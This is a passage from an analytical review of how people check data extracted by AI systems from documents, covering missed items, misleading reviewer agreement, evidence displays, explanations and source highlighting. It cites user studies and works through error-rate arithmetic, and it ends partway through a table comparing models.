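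How much this matters depends on how often the software leaves things out. The models that Li and colleagues tested on clinical trials were mostly right in what they extracted but consistently left out key information. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that the most common error was marking a field "not specified" when the paper did contain the information. But in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, more of the extracted items were incorrect (13.4%) than missing (7.9%).

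*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers, describes most of the faults as omitted details that "can easily be filled in with human verification". That may be true of details such as a missing range next to an average, because a reviewer who checks the average in the source will probably see the range beside it. But Levy and colleagues' result concerns items for which the machine returned nothing at all, and it looks unsafe to assume that reviewers will fill those gaps.

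Using several models doesn't solve the problem. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models look for numerical loan covenants in 15,600 annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These covenants are conditions that a borrower must meet, such as keeping debt below four times earnings. Gun then had two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a sample of the filings in full, and personally settled the cases where they disagreed.

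Of 140 sampled filings in which all four models found a covenant threshold, 138 did contain one, but so did 16 of the 220 sampled filings in which all four found nothing. Gun estimates that about 5% of all filings that every model marked empty contain a threshold, with an interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. This means all four models missed about one in eight of the filings that do contain one.

All 16 omissions came from rules that the four models shared:

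| Cause | Filings |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The clause was outside the passages selected for the models | 5 |
| The threshold was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| All four models extracted the threshold, but the software discarded it because the sentence crossed a page break | 1 |

Half of these are arguably differences of definition, since Gun's idea of a threshold was broader than the prompt's. The estimate falls to about 1% if it includes only plain tests that the borrower must pass at each testing date. The five clauses outside the selected passages are more troubling for anyone designing a review screen. The models read only those passages, a median of 12% of a document's text, so a reviewer who saw only the same text could not have found the five clauses.

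Empty fields can also be reliable. In a companion paper, *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), Gun looked at 40 sections of annual reports in which four models had found no economic shock affecting the company. A stronger model found no missed shocks. With only 40 sections, the true rate of missed shocks could be as high as 9%, so this doesn't contradict the covenant result. It suggests that the only way to learn how far to trust empty fields is to sample some and read the documents.

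### Compared with people working alone

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistance in six systematic reviews that were already under way. For each of 63 studies, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while a separate process used only people. Adjudicators who didn't know which process had produced which data then compared the results. There were 9,341 data elements, about 150 per study.

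| | AI plus verifier | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of the available data that a process captured, and positive predictive value is the share of the captured data that was correct. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

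The gain of two percentage points is small and less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals for accuracy, 90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%, are about as wide as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. But an extractor who misunderstands a trial's design may get a dozen elements wrong at once, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Both processes were also judged against human work, which the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls "enhanced human data extraction". Any mistakes left in that work would count against whichever process got those elements right. The safest conclusion is that the AI-assisted process was faster and no less accurate. The models in the study, Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

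The final accuracy of 91.0% doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the verifiers caught. If Claude got 12% of the elements wrong and 9% were still wrong after verification, the verifiers removed a quarter of the errors. If it got 30% wrong, they removed 70%. These cases would require very different changes to the review process, and only Claude's answers from before verification would distinguish them.

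Missed items were the most common error in both processes, as the low sensitivity and high predictive value suggest. People who extract data from scratch also miss a lot, and in these reviews they missed slightly more than the verifiers did. This qualifies the findings of Levy and colleagues. Pre-filling may make people less thorough in looking for items the machine missed, but the machine also finds items they would have missed.

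A much smaller trial points in the same direction. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.5% better accuracy and 63.4% less time when people corrected the output of the paper's system, TrialMind, instead of extracting data by hand. Only two people took part, each with five studies per method, so these figures are very weak evidence.

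### When everyone agrees with the machine

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, studied people who extract side effects from cancer patients' medical notes. Drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour can also make it attack healthy organs. Research staff work out from the notes whether this has happened, how severe it was on a five-grade scale, and whether the doctors blamed the drug. The AI system did this for six side effects, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart, and highlighted the passages it relied on.

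Seventeen staff, mostly clinical research coordinators, extracted data from 20 notes. Each person did half of the notes by hand and half with the AI's answers filled in, in random order. The median time per note was 428 seconds by hand and 242 seconds with the AI, a drop of 43.5%. The AI's answers may not account for all of this drop, because people working by hand used a spreadsheet, which they rated as much less usable than the purpose-built screen they used with the AI.

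Accuracy improved modestly with the AI. On the strictest measure, the share of notes in which people got all six current severity grades right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Even with the AI, then, they got at least one grade wrong in about three notes out of four. The share of individual grades they got right rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which was not statistically significant. Of the 14 people whose score on this measure changed, eight did better with the AI and six did worse. Accuracy in recording whether the doctors blamed the drug improved more clearly, from 86.4% to 92.8%.

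Agreement between the reviewers changed far more. Gallifant and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For current severity grades, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other.

Agreement between two reviewers is not a reliable sign of accuracy when both start from the same machine's output. Project managers often treat agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, so higher agreement looks like a large improvement in quality. That reasoning works when people read the document independently, because the most likely reason for two of them to give the same answer is that it's in the document.

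Gun sets out the algebra for models, and it applies just as well to reviewers. For a numerical field, split the value that reviewer A records into three parts:

recorded value of A = true value + shared error + A's own error

Do the same for reviewer B and subtract:

difference between A and B = A's own error − B's own error

Subtracting one reviewer's value from the other's cancels out both the true value and the error they share. Anything that reduces the reviewers' own errors will therefore raise agreement, but no measure of agreement can detect an error that both reviewers took from the machine.

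If two people each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no fields wrong, independently of each other, they will agree on 68% of the fields and both be wrong on 4%. If they instead both accept everything from a machine that is wrong on 20% of the fields, they will agree on every field and both be wrong on 20%. Each person is as accurate as before, but comparing their answers no longer reveals any errors, so the money spent on the second reviewer is wasted.

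In Gun's covenant data, the software at first counted only thresholds in the body of each annual report. When Gun also counted those in attached loan documents, the share of filings with a threshold rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by 0.3 points at most, so a researcher who watched only the agreement rate would have missed the omission. Including the extra thresholds also cut the apparent growth in covenant disclosure since the early 2000s by about two-fifths.

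In Gallifant and colleagues' study, some of the added agreement must reflect better answers, since accuracy also rose. But a four-point gain in grading accuracy seems too small to explain a jump in alpha from 0.22 to 0.85. In a preparatory study, two coordinators used the system on 299 notes. Their agreement with each other on severity was 0.80 on a similar scale called kappa, and their agreement with the AI averaged 0.89. Since they agreed more with the AI than with each other, a good part of their agreement probably came from the AI. However, the same pattern would appear if the AI were usually right and each coordinator made occasional mistakes.

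Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement probably comes from anchoring on the AI's suggestions, and that they could not separate better consistency from complacency. They also argue that consistency is valuable in itself. If two hospitals grade the same side effect differently, nobody can pool their data, so a shared convention may be more useful than slightly more accurate but inconsistent grading. That argument is fair for grades that depend on judgement, but much weaker for a date or an amount, where there is a right answer. Shared mistakes are also worse for later analysis than scattered ones, because they don't average out.

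An experiment could settle the matter by giving some reviewers deliberately wrong suggestions and checking whether they agree on the wrong answer. Gallifant and colleagues leave the detection of model errors to future work. The answer would matter in practice because the system did worse on new notes than on the older ones, which included the 20 used in this study. On the older notes, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.92 for detecting current side effects. On three months of new notes, which it processed in the background, the score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores combine severity, attribution to the drug and certainty, so the comparison is rough.

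### How reviewers can miss errors and still come out ahead

These results fit together once the comparison is clear. Levy and colleagues and Beck and colleagues measured the detection rate, *d*. Gartlehner and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues compared the data after review with the data that people produce alone. Let *h* be the error rate of a person working alone. By the earlier formula for the error rate after review, the machine and reviewer together do better when

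*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *h*

In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, a person working alone got 11% of the values wrong (*h*). Suppose that a machine gets 15% wrong (*e*) and the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones (*f*). The reviewer then needs to catch only about a third of the machine's errors to match a person working alone, so a reviewer who misses more than half of them can still end up with fewer errors than that person.

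Levy and colleagues' figures show how this happens in practice. Their notes contained 449 concepts. The table estimates how a typical participant would have handled two groups of these concepts, excluding the 65 or so that came with a wrong label.

| | Concepts | Found with blank notes | Found with pre-filled notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled correctly | 276 | 238 | 274 |
| Left out by the software | 108 | 80 | 63 |
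| Both | 384 | 318 | 337 |

The estimate is crude because it multiplies medians from small groups, and because the second row counts a concept as found even if the participant mislabelled it. But it agrees with the overall result that people with pre-filled notes captured slightly more than people without. They gained 36 concepts that they would otherwise have overlooked or mislabelled, and lost 17 that they would otherwise have found.

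The 17 concepts are the ones the software can't handle, so they aren't a random selection. They are often unusual, and often what a person is there to find. Levy and colleagues point out that if someone trains the next model on these notes, the reviewers' work will seem to confirm that there was nothing to find. The trade-off is good for someone who only wants a count of diabetic patients, but bad for someone looking for a rare complication.

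The inequality also shows why comparing reviewers with unaided people becomes less informative about the reviewers as software improves. If the machine gets 5% of the values wrong and a person alone gets 11% wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will beat the person by six percentage points. A trial that reports only the reviewer's and the unaided person's error rates would count this as a success for human oversight. It should also report the machine's own error rate, so that readers can see whether the reviewer improved on it.

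## Showing the source beside the value

Reviewers check a value faster when the evidence for it is close at hand, but it is much less certain that they catch more errors. Explanations written by a language model, a common kind of support, seem to make them catch fewer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants missed about a third of the errors even though the source, an emissions table, was on the same screen as the value.

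### What the screen can show

The simplest choice is to open the whole document next to the form. The reviewer can then see everything, including the headings, the footnotes and the value the machine should have taken, but has to search for the relevant part. A link to the document takes up less room but requires a click. Citations in answers from ChatGPT and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, open the source in a side panel. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a person who follows such a citation still has to decide whether the text supports the statement.

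Software can also pick out the few sentences or paragraphs that best match the value and show them as plain text. The reviewer reads much less, but sees only what the software picked.

A cropped image of the page keeps the layout of a table and bypasses the OCR. If the OCR has misread Jelmoli's 533 as 583, a text passage will repeat the mistake, but the image will show 533. However, a tight crop of the Scope 3 row could cut off the year headings, which would make 869, the figure for 2019, look like a good answer for 2020. None of the experiments in this section tested cropped images.

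The last option is a written explanation, in which a model gives reasons for the value. The reviewer can read it without looking at the source.

### Whole articles, passages and explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three of these options. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform and randomly split them into groups of 54. Each person checked 15 answers, covering five fields in each of three news articles about research on threatened species. The fields ranged from the study's location to the actions it recommended.

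On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. The language model had extracted every answer correctly, so the researchers told it to produce "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the right ones in format and detail. For example, the wrong location for a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada.

All three groups clicked a button beside an answer to open the evidence in a side panel. One group got a searchable PDF of the full article. Another got three paragraphs, chosen by a standard search algorithm that ranks text by the words it shares with the answer and the field name. The third got a model's explanation. The second and third groups could not open the article.

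| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The third row shows that participants given explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. A manager who saw only the first two rows might well choose the explanation, because it cut the time by 45% and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Participants were also equally confident in their judgements whatever information they had.

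### What the accuracy score hides

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to work out the detection rate. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* the share of answers accepted, *d* the detection rate and *F* the rate of false rejection. With 30% of the answers wrong,

*A* = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3*d*

*P* = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *F* and leaves

*d* = (*A* − *P* + 0.3) / 0.6

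| Calculated from the averages | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False rejection | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors missed per 100 answers | 7.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| Correct answers rejected per 100 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 1.4 |

These calculated figures assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. Irons and colleagues show the detection rates only in a chart, but their statistical tests are consistent with these figures. On wrong answers, people with explanations did 1.18 standard deviations worse than people with the article and 1.78 worse than people with passages.

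Overall accuracy understates the increase in missed errors. With the explanation instead of the whole article, people missed ten more errors per 100 answers but rejected five fewer correct ones, so accuracy was only five points lower.

The score would be even more misleading with better extraction software. Suppose that 5% of the values were wrong and that people kept the same detection and false rejection rates, which they probably wouldn't, since people reject fewer values when errors are rare. Accuracy would then be 95% with explanations, 90% with the whole article and 84% with passages. Explanations would score highest even though reviewers who saw them missed three in five errors.

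By the signal detection formulas, sensitivity is almost the same for the article (1.97), the passages (1.87) and the explanation (1.83). The criterion, or reluctance to say "wrong", is 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively. This rough analysis suggests that explanations made people much less willing to object but barely changed their ability to discriminate.

The 41% detection rate may reflect the model's explanations more than the participants' ability to spot errors. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations in the study. If participants simply followed the explanations, their detection rate would equal the share of wrong answers that had explanations of this kind.

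The instructions probably made matters worse. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, which sounds like an independent second opinion. They might have been warier of a text labelled as an argument for the answer. However, they didn't trust the explanation itself any more than other participants trusted the article or the passages. Instead, their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers rose. Irons and colleagues suspect a loop in which people accept more answers, infer that the AI is good and then check it less.

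The result for passages may overstate their benefit. A model invented the wrong answers, so their key words often wouldn't have been in the article. For example, a reader shown three paragraphs about Scotland can easily reject "Alberta". A value taken from the wrong cell, such as 869, does appear in the source, so reviewers don't get that clue. The researchers also dropped articles for which participants hadn't opened the evidence, or had opened it for too few answers. All the detection rates therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, which a reviewer in a hurry may not do.

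### Answers drawn from several places

Irons and colleagues also split the fields into simple ones, such as the location, and ones that needed a list or a summary, such as the threats to the animal. For simple fields, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

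Short evidence can make these answers hard to check. If an answer lists four threats and the three paragraphs mention two of them, the reviewer can't tell whether the machine made up the others or found them elsewhere in the article. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article, perhaps because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. People with explanations accepted more. The researchers made this comparison only after the main analysis, and the suggested motive is speculation, partly theirs, so it needs a proper test.

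In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021) tested an older tool that offers five candidate sentences for each field. At least one of the five was relevant in a median of 88% of cases, but in only about 63% for sample size and eligibility criteria. Over 75 clinical trials, the tool cut the first reviewer's time from 21.6 hours to 17.9, a reduction of about three minutes per trial. Modern retrieval should do better, but eligibility criteria will still span more than one sentence.

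Shortening the evidence further can remove what the reviewer needs. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a method that deletes sentences from a text as long as the model still gives the same answer from the rest. The remaining text is short and supports the answer in the sense that the model would repeat it, but the method works the same way when the answer is wrong. If the model ignored a footnote that limits a figure to one building, deleting the footnote won't change the answer, so the method deletes it. The reviewer then doesn't see the sentence that would have exposed the mistake.

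Letting reviewers decide when to stop may be a better way to keep reading short. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims against either a fixed selection of sentences or sentences that appeared one at a time, with the most useful first. They read more than they needed in 35% of cases with the fixed selection and 10% with the ranked sentences. They made wrong decisions in 3% and 1% of cases, respectively. Errors were so rare that the difference in accuracy means little, but the reduction in unnecessary reading is a good argument for a "show more" button.

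### Links placed by hand

In Irons and colleagues' study, every group had to click to see the evidence. Li (2025), in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, describes a trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that displays a journal article next to the data collection form and permanently links each entry to its place in the article. The trial put 52 people with data extraction experience into 26 pairs, each with a more and a less experienced member. Every pair worked on six articles, using each of three methods on two of them.

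In two of the methods, the less experienced person filled in the form and the more experienced one verified it, with the software in one method and without it in the other. In the third, both filled in the form independently and then settled their differences. The protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), required the first person to pin the supporting text in the PDF for every answer. The verifier could then see the pins, change any answer and discuss it with the first person.

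| | Items wrong at the end |
|---|---|
| Verification with linked sources | 17% |
| Ordinary verification | 16% |
| Independent double extraction | 15% |

The odds of an error were 1.08 times as high with linked sources as with ordinary verification (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.17), and 1.12 times as high as with independent extraction (1.03 to 1.22). The links did not improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it. The median study had 121 items, so one percentage point in the error rate is about one item. The linked method took 20 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification (95% confidence interval 1 to 40) and 46 minutes less than independent extraction (26 to 66).

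An earlier report by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, gives error rates of 18%, 17% and 17% for the three methods, and times of about 90 minutes for both kinds of verification and 142 minutes for independent extraction. Even by these figures, the saving came from having one person verify another's work instead of extracting everything twice. People who did this without the tool saved just as much time.

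Not all of this applies to machine extraction. The recorded time covers both people's work, including the first person's pinning, so the extra 20 minutes may have little to do with checking. The verifier's share might even have got shorter. Software that creates its own links would avoid the pinning.

The accuracy result is harder to dismiss, because the verifier's job closely resembles a reviewer's. The links came from someone who had just read the text, so they were probably more accurate than many that software produces. If finding the relevant passage had been the main obstacle to catching errors, these links should have helped.

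One likely reason they didn't is that the trial counted omissions as errors, and an item the first person overlooked has no pin. A pin also shows where a colleague looked, which may lead the verifier to repeat the colleague's misreading. Macnamara raised the same worry about highlighted passages. About one item in six was still wrong after checking, so many of these items must have been hard to interpret even with the right paragraph in view. The result might be different for invoices.

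The links did leave a record of where each value came from. That record is valuable if somebody questions the data a year later, whether or not the links reduced errors.

### The cost of looking away

Keeping the source near the value should still matter, because when related facts are in two places, a person has to hold one in mind while looking for the other. Psychologists call this split attention. To check 533, a reviewer has to remember the number, scope, year and unit while moving from the form to Jelmoli's table. If the table is in another window, the reviewer may forget one of these and have to go back once or twice.

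In experiments that varied the effort needed to look something up, people relied on memory even when looking took only slightly more effort and memory led to more mistakes. A reviewer with the report in another window may therefore read the table once and judge several fields from memory. They will probably remember the number better than the unit or the footnote.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) shows how much navigation a better layout can save people who check the work of a web agent, an AI that browses websites to complete a task. The system selects the pages the agent's answer depended on and displays them, live and highlighted, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In the study, the comparison screen showed the answer with ordinary source links. Both screens included a log of the agent's steps.

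On correctly completed tasks, 39.0% of participants' moves were between the agent's answer and a separate browser when they had source links, compared with 9.6% when they had HANSEL. They also finished these tasks faster with HANSEL, averaging 130.4 seconds instead of 167.7. These differences can't be attributed to the source's nearness alone, because HANSEL also chose the pages, highlighted the evidence and saved people from setting up the search again.

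### Preference and performance

The same study shows why such a screen should be judged with care. Its 14 participants each did eight tasks, four with each screen, and the agent was wrong in half of them. Participants had to submit the right answer themselves, so noticing a mistake wasn't enough.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted, agent wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
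| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| "Helped me identify potential problems" (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 4.00 |

The difference in overall accuracy between HANSEL and source links wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, the success rates correspond to 19 out of 28 tasks with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 with source links. People felt much better at finding problems with HANSEL, but they succeeded on only two more tasks. A study of 14 people can't rule out a useful improvement in detection, however. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right. Zhang and colleagues recognize the danger of trusting the evidence too much.

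*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite effect on trust. Its screen breaks a model's answer into separate claims, matches them to claims in the source papers, and shows which of the answer's claims have no match and what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited model-written drafts about Mars exploration with this screen and with a simpler one that showed the source text when they clicked a sentence.

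Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with the simpler screen. But they kept about as much of the draft. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler screen. They also found PaperTrail less usable, and several complained of clutter or slow responses. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took around 90 seconds to answer. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

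The study's measure is too crude to prove that doubt doesn't lead to checking. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted changed words and had no answer key, so a participant who checked a sentence, found it correct and left it alone would look just like one who never checked. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through without using the interface, though a real team would include people who do that.

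Someone choosing between two layouts would learn more by testing both with the same known errors than by asking people which one they trust or prefer.

### Highlights and arguments

Highlights can help people find evidence, but they can also make people more likely to trust the answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some answers had highlights linking each step to the facts it used. Highlights cut the average checking time by 15 seconds, to 47 seconds. They made students more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong. With highlights, students recognized only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.

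*PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that marks the evidence on the web page itself, did better. People's accuracy rose from 71% to 86% when the answer was correct and from 60% to 70% when it was wrong. They also confirmed correct answers faster, in 71 seconds instead of 82, but spent about the same time on wrong ones.

The length of the text may explain the difference. PageGuide's pages were deliberately long and dense, so people without help could easily miss the evidence. The questions in *HoT* were short enough to read in full, so people needed little help finding the evidence, and the highlights may mostly have made the answer look well supported. The studies differ in other ways too, but if length is the reason, highlighting is more useful on page 60 of an annual report than on a one-page invoice.

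An explanation goes further than a highlight because it gives the reviewer a conclusion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations when people had nothing else to rely on. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The detection rates here follow from their reported accuracy figures.

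| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The numbers don't fully support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each detection rate rests on about 100 judgements, so gaps of five or six points could be chance, and the model's full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as the two-sided version. The two-sided version is still the more promising design, because its accuracy didn't come from people accepting answers indiscriminately.

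A reviewer of extracted data is better off than these participants, because the reviewer can check the value against the source. But a fluent explanation may keep the reviewer from opening the source. For example, a model that has taken 869 from the wrong year's column can truthfully write that the figure appears in the Scope 3 row of the company's emissions table, without mentioning the year. Asking the same model to justify its value doesn't add independent evidence, because the justification can rest on the same misreading.

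### Matching the evidence to the field

A passage or a cropped image is a sensible default for a date, an amount or another short value from one place. Irons and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on simple fields, and passages were faster overall. The image is safer if the text came from OCR. The excerpt should include anything needed to interpret the value, such as the row and column headings, the unit and any footnote.

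Checkers need the whole document, opened at the relevant page, to verify lists, summaries and values that depend on a definition. They also need it for empty fields, because an excerpt can't show that a fact is missing from the rest of a report.

Even for short values, the full page should be one click away, especially when the reviewer is about to reject something. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 values, of which 50 are wrong. At the rates calculated from Irons and colleagues' study, people with passages would catch between three and four more errors than people with the whole article, but they would also reject 64 more correct values. If one in 18 of those extra rejections led to a wrong replacement in the database, that would cancel the gain. Looking at the full page before a rejection takes effect would probably prevent many of these mistaken rejections.

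Some values need a written explanation. If the machine added two figures to get a total, the total may not appear anywhere in the document, so the reviewer has to know which figures were added. The screen can show both figures and their sum, with a source link for each figure, and leave out any statement that the result is correct.

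## Linking a value to the right place in the source

Many systems extract a value first and then search the source for a place to link it to. The highlight on the page therefore often doesn't show where the machine read the value, though it appears to. The link can point to the wrong place even when the value is correct, or to a passage that seems to support a wrong value.

### How the highlight gets onto the page

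A highlight on the screen is a rectangle defined by a page number and four edges. OCR software records a rectangle for every word it reads, and most digital PDFs also store the positions of their text. The system therefore has to work out which words correspond to each value.

The model can be prompted to return each value with the exact words that support it, which software then finds and highlights on the page. This works only if the model copies the words accurately, and it suits sentences better than tables. For example, a quote of Jelmoli's Scope 3 row, "Scope 3 869 533", contains the figures for two years but doesn't show which years they are. Even an accurate quote may not be where the model got the value. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved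 documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Software can also search the page for the value after extraction. According to *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), this is "the standard mapping pipeline in deployed systems", probably because it works with any extraction product. It fails when the value occurs more than once or when the machine has reformatted it. In one of the paper's test sets, the search found no match for 7.5% of fields, including 688 of the 1,263 fields in one currency column.

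A third method gives the model each piece of text with its position or an identifier, which the model returns with the value. Two occurrences of 533 then stay distinct. But every processing step, including the one that rebuilds the table, has to preserve this information, and the model can still return the wrong position or identifier.

Harikrishnan and colleagues tested another option, a small vision model that takes the page image and draws a box for each extracted value. They counted a box as right if it overlapped enough with the correct one.

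| Fields with the right box | Business documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 57% | 69% | 67% |
| Vision model, no extra training | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| Vision model, trained to locate evidence | 85% | 59% | 70% |

The trained model did far better than the search on the documents in the first column, which resembled its training documents. The search did better on the shareholder notices, a printed form whose values appear exactly as extracted. A team that handles one fixed form may therefore need only the search, but even the best result in the table leaves about one box in seven wrong or missing.

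### A search that confirms the wrong value

Suppose a field is for Scope 3 emissions in 2020 and the table looks like this. The Scope 3 row is Jelmoli's, and the Scope 1 row is invented.

| Tonnes | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 533 | 498 |
| Scope 3 | 869 | 533 |

A search for the correctly extracted value, 533, finds two matches. Software that takes the first match highlights the wrong one, the Scope 1 figure for 2019. A careful reviewer may then reject a correct value. A hurried reviewer sees that the numbers match and accepts it, so the database has the right value but a wrong link that will confuse whoever audits it later.

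Other outputs produce stranger results:

| Extracted value | Search result | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 533 (correct) | Two matches | Perhaps the wrong year and scope |
| 869 (wrong year) | One match | A clean highlight around 869 |
| 583 (OCR misread 533) | One match in the OCR text | A box around the printed 533 |
| 533,000 kg (correct, converted) | No match | No highlight |

The value from the wrong year gets the cleanest link of the four, because a text search confirms any number copied from the document. Bayes' rule shows how little a match means:

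odds of a right value after a match = odds before × P(match if right) / P(match if wrong)

Searching the source for a value copied from the wrong cell always finds a match. If reformatting hides 7% of right values, the search finds only the other 93%. A match therefore slightly lowers the odds that a value is right rather than copied from the wrong cell. Yet a green tick that means "found in the source" will look like strong evidence that the value is right.

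The screen could at least show the number of matches and let the reviewer step through them. Harikrishnan and colleagues use that number to help estimate whether a link is right. Their software was worse at telling right values from wrong ones when a form had several fields of the same type, such as two dates. They recommend treating such forms as riskier even when the highlighted place looks plausible.

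A misplaced box can also be a warning that the value is wrong. On business documents, the value was right only 30% of the time when the trained vision model put the box in the wrong place, compared with 60% overall. Both figures are low partly because the scoring counted many differences in format as errors. A reviewer who notices a misplaced box should probably check the value more carefully rather than dismiss the box as a display fault.

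### What a tight highlight leaves out

A tight box around 869, like a tight crop, leaves out the column heading that would expose the error. It may also leave out a unit that appears only in the table's title, or a restriction to certain stores that appears only in a footnote.

Researchers have begun to define evidence more broadly. *TraceBack* (2026) links an answer to all the table cells it depends on, including those used in intermediate steps. *DocAttriBench* (2026) requires models to draw a box around the entire table, paragraph or figure. A whole table takes longer to read, so a sensible compromise is to show the table, mark the value's cell strongly and shade its row and column headings. Long tables need their headings repeated at the top of the cropped image.

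Quotes can be too short in the same way. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 clinical questions, asking them to answer from medical guidelines and give an exact quote for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. When software searched the sections the model had read for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the missing evidence was usually available. A clinical claim usually has more parts than a database field, so quotes should fully support short values more often. But "533 tonnes, Scope 3, 2020, whole company" also has several parts, and a quote of "533" supports only one of them.

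Showing ranked sentences one at a time keeps the reading short while letting people see more if they need it. The software chooses each sentence to add something new to those already shown. This also helped the five participants in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* reach the right verdict on 94% of claims, compared with 74% with a fixed selection. Most of the difference came from claims they couldn't decide, which made up 5% when sentences were shown one at a time and 23% with the fixed selection. People with the fixed selection couldn't ask for more sentences.

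Ranking source sentences is harder when the evidence is spread across several of them. On a scale where 1 means the necessary sentences came first, GPT-4o scored 0.94 when a claim needed one sentence and 0.51 when it needed three or more. For an emissions figure, a fixed order might work better: the cell with its headings, then the footnotes, then the page that defines the company's reporting boundary.

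### How often links fail to support the value

Models that give almost identical answers can point to very different places in the source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models questions about PDFs that averaged 41 pages, and required them to draw a box around the evidence.

| | Average answer score (out of 100) | Good answer with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
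| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
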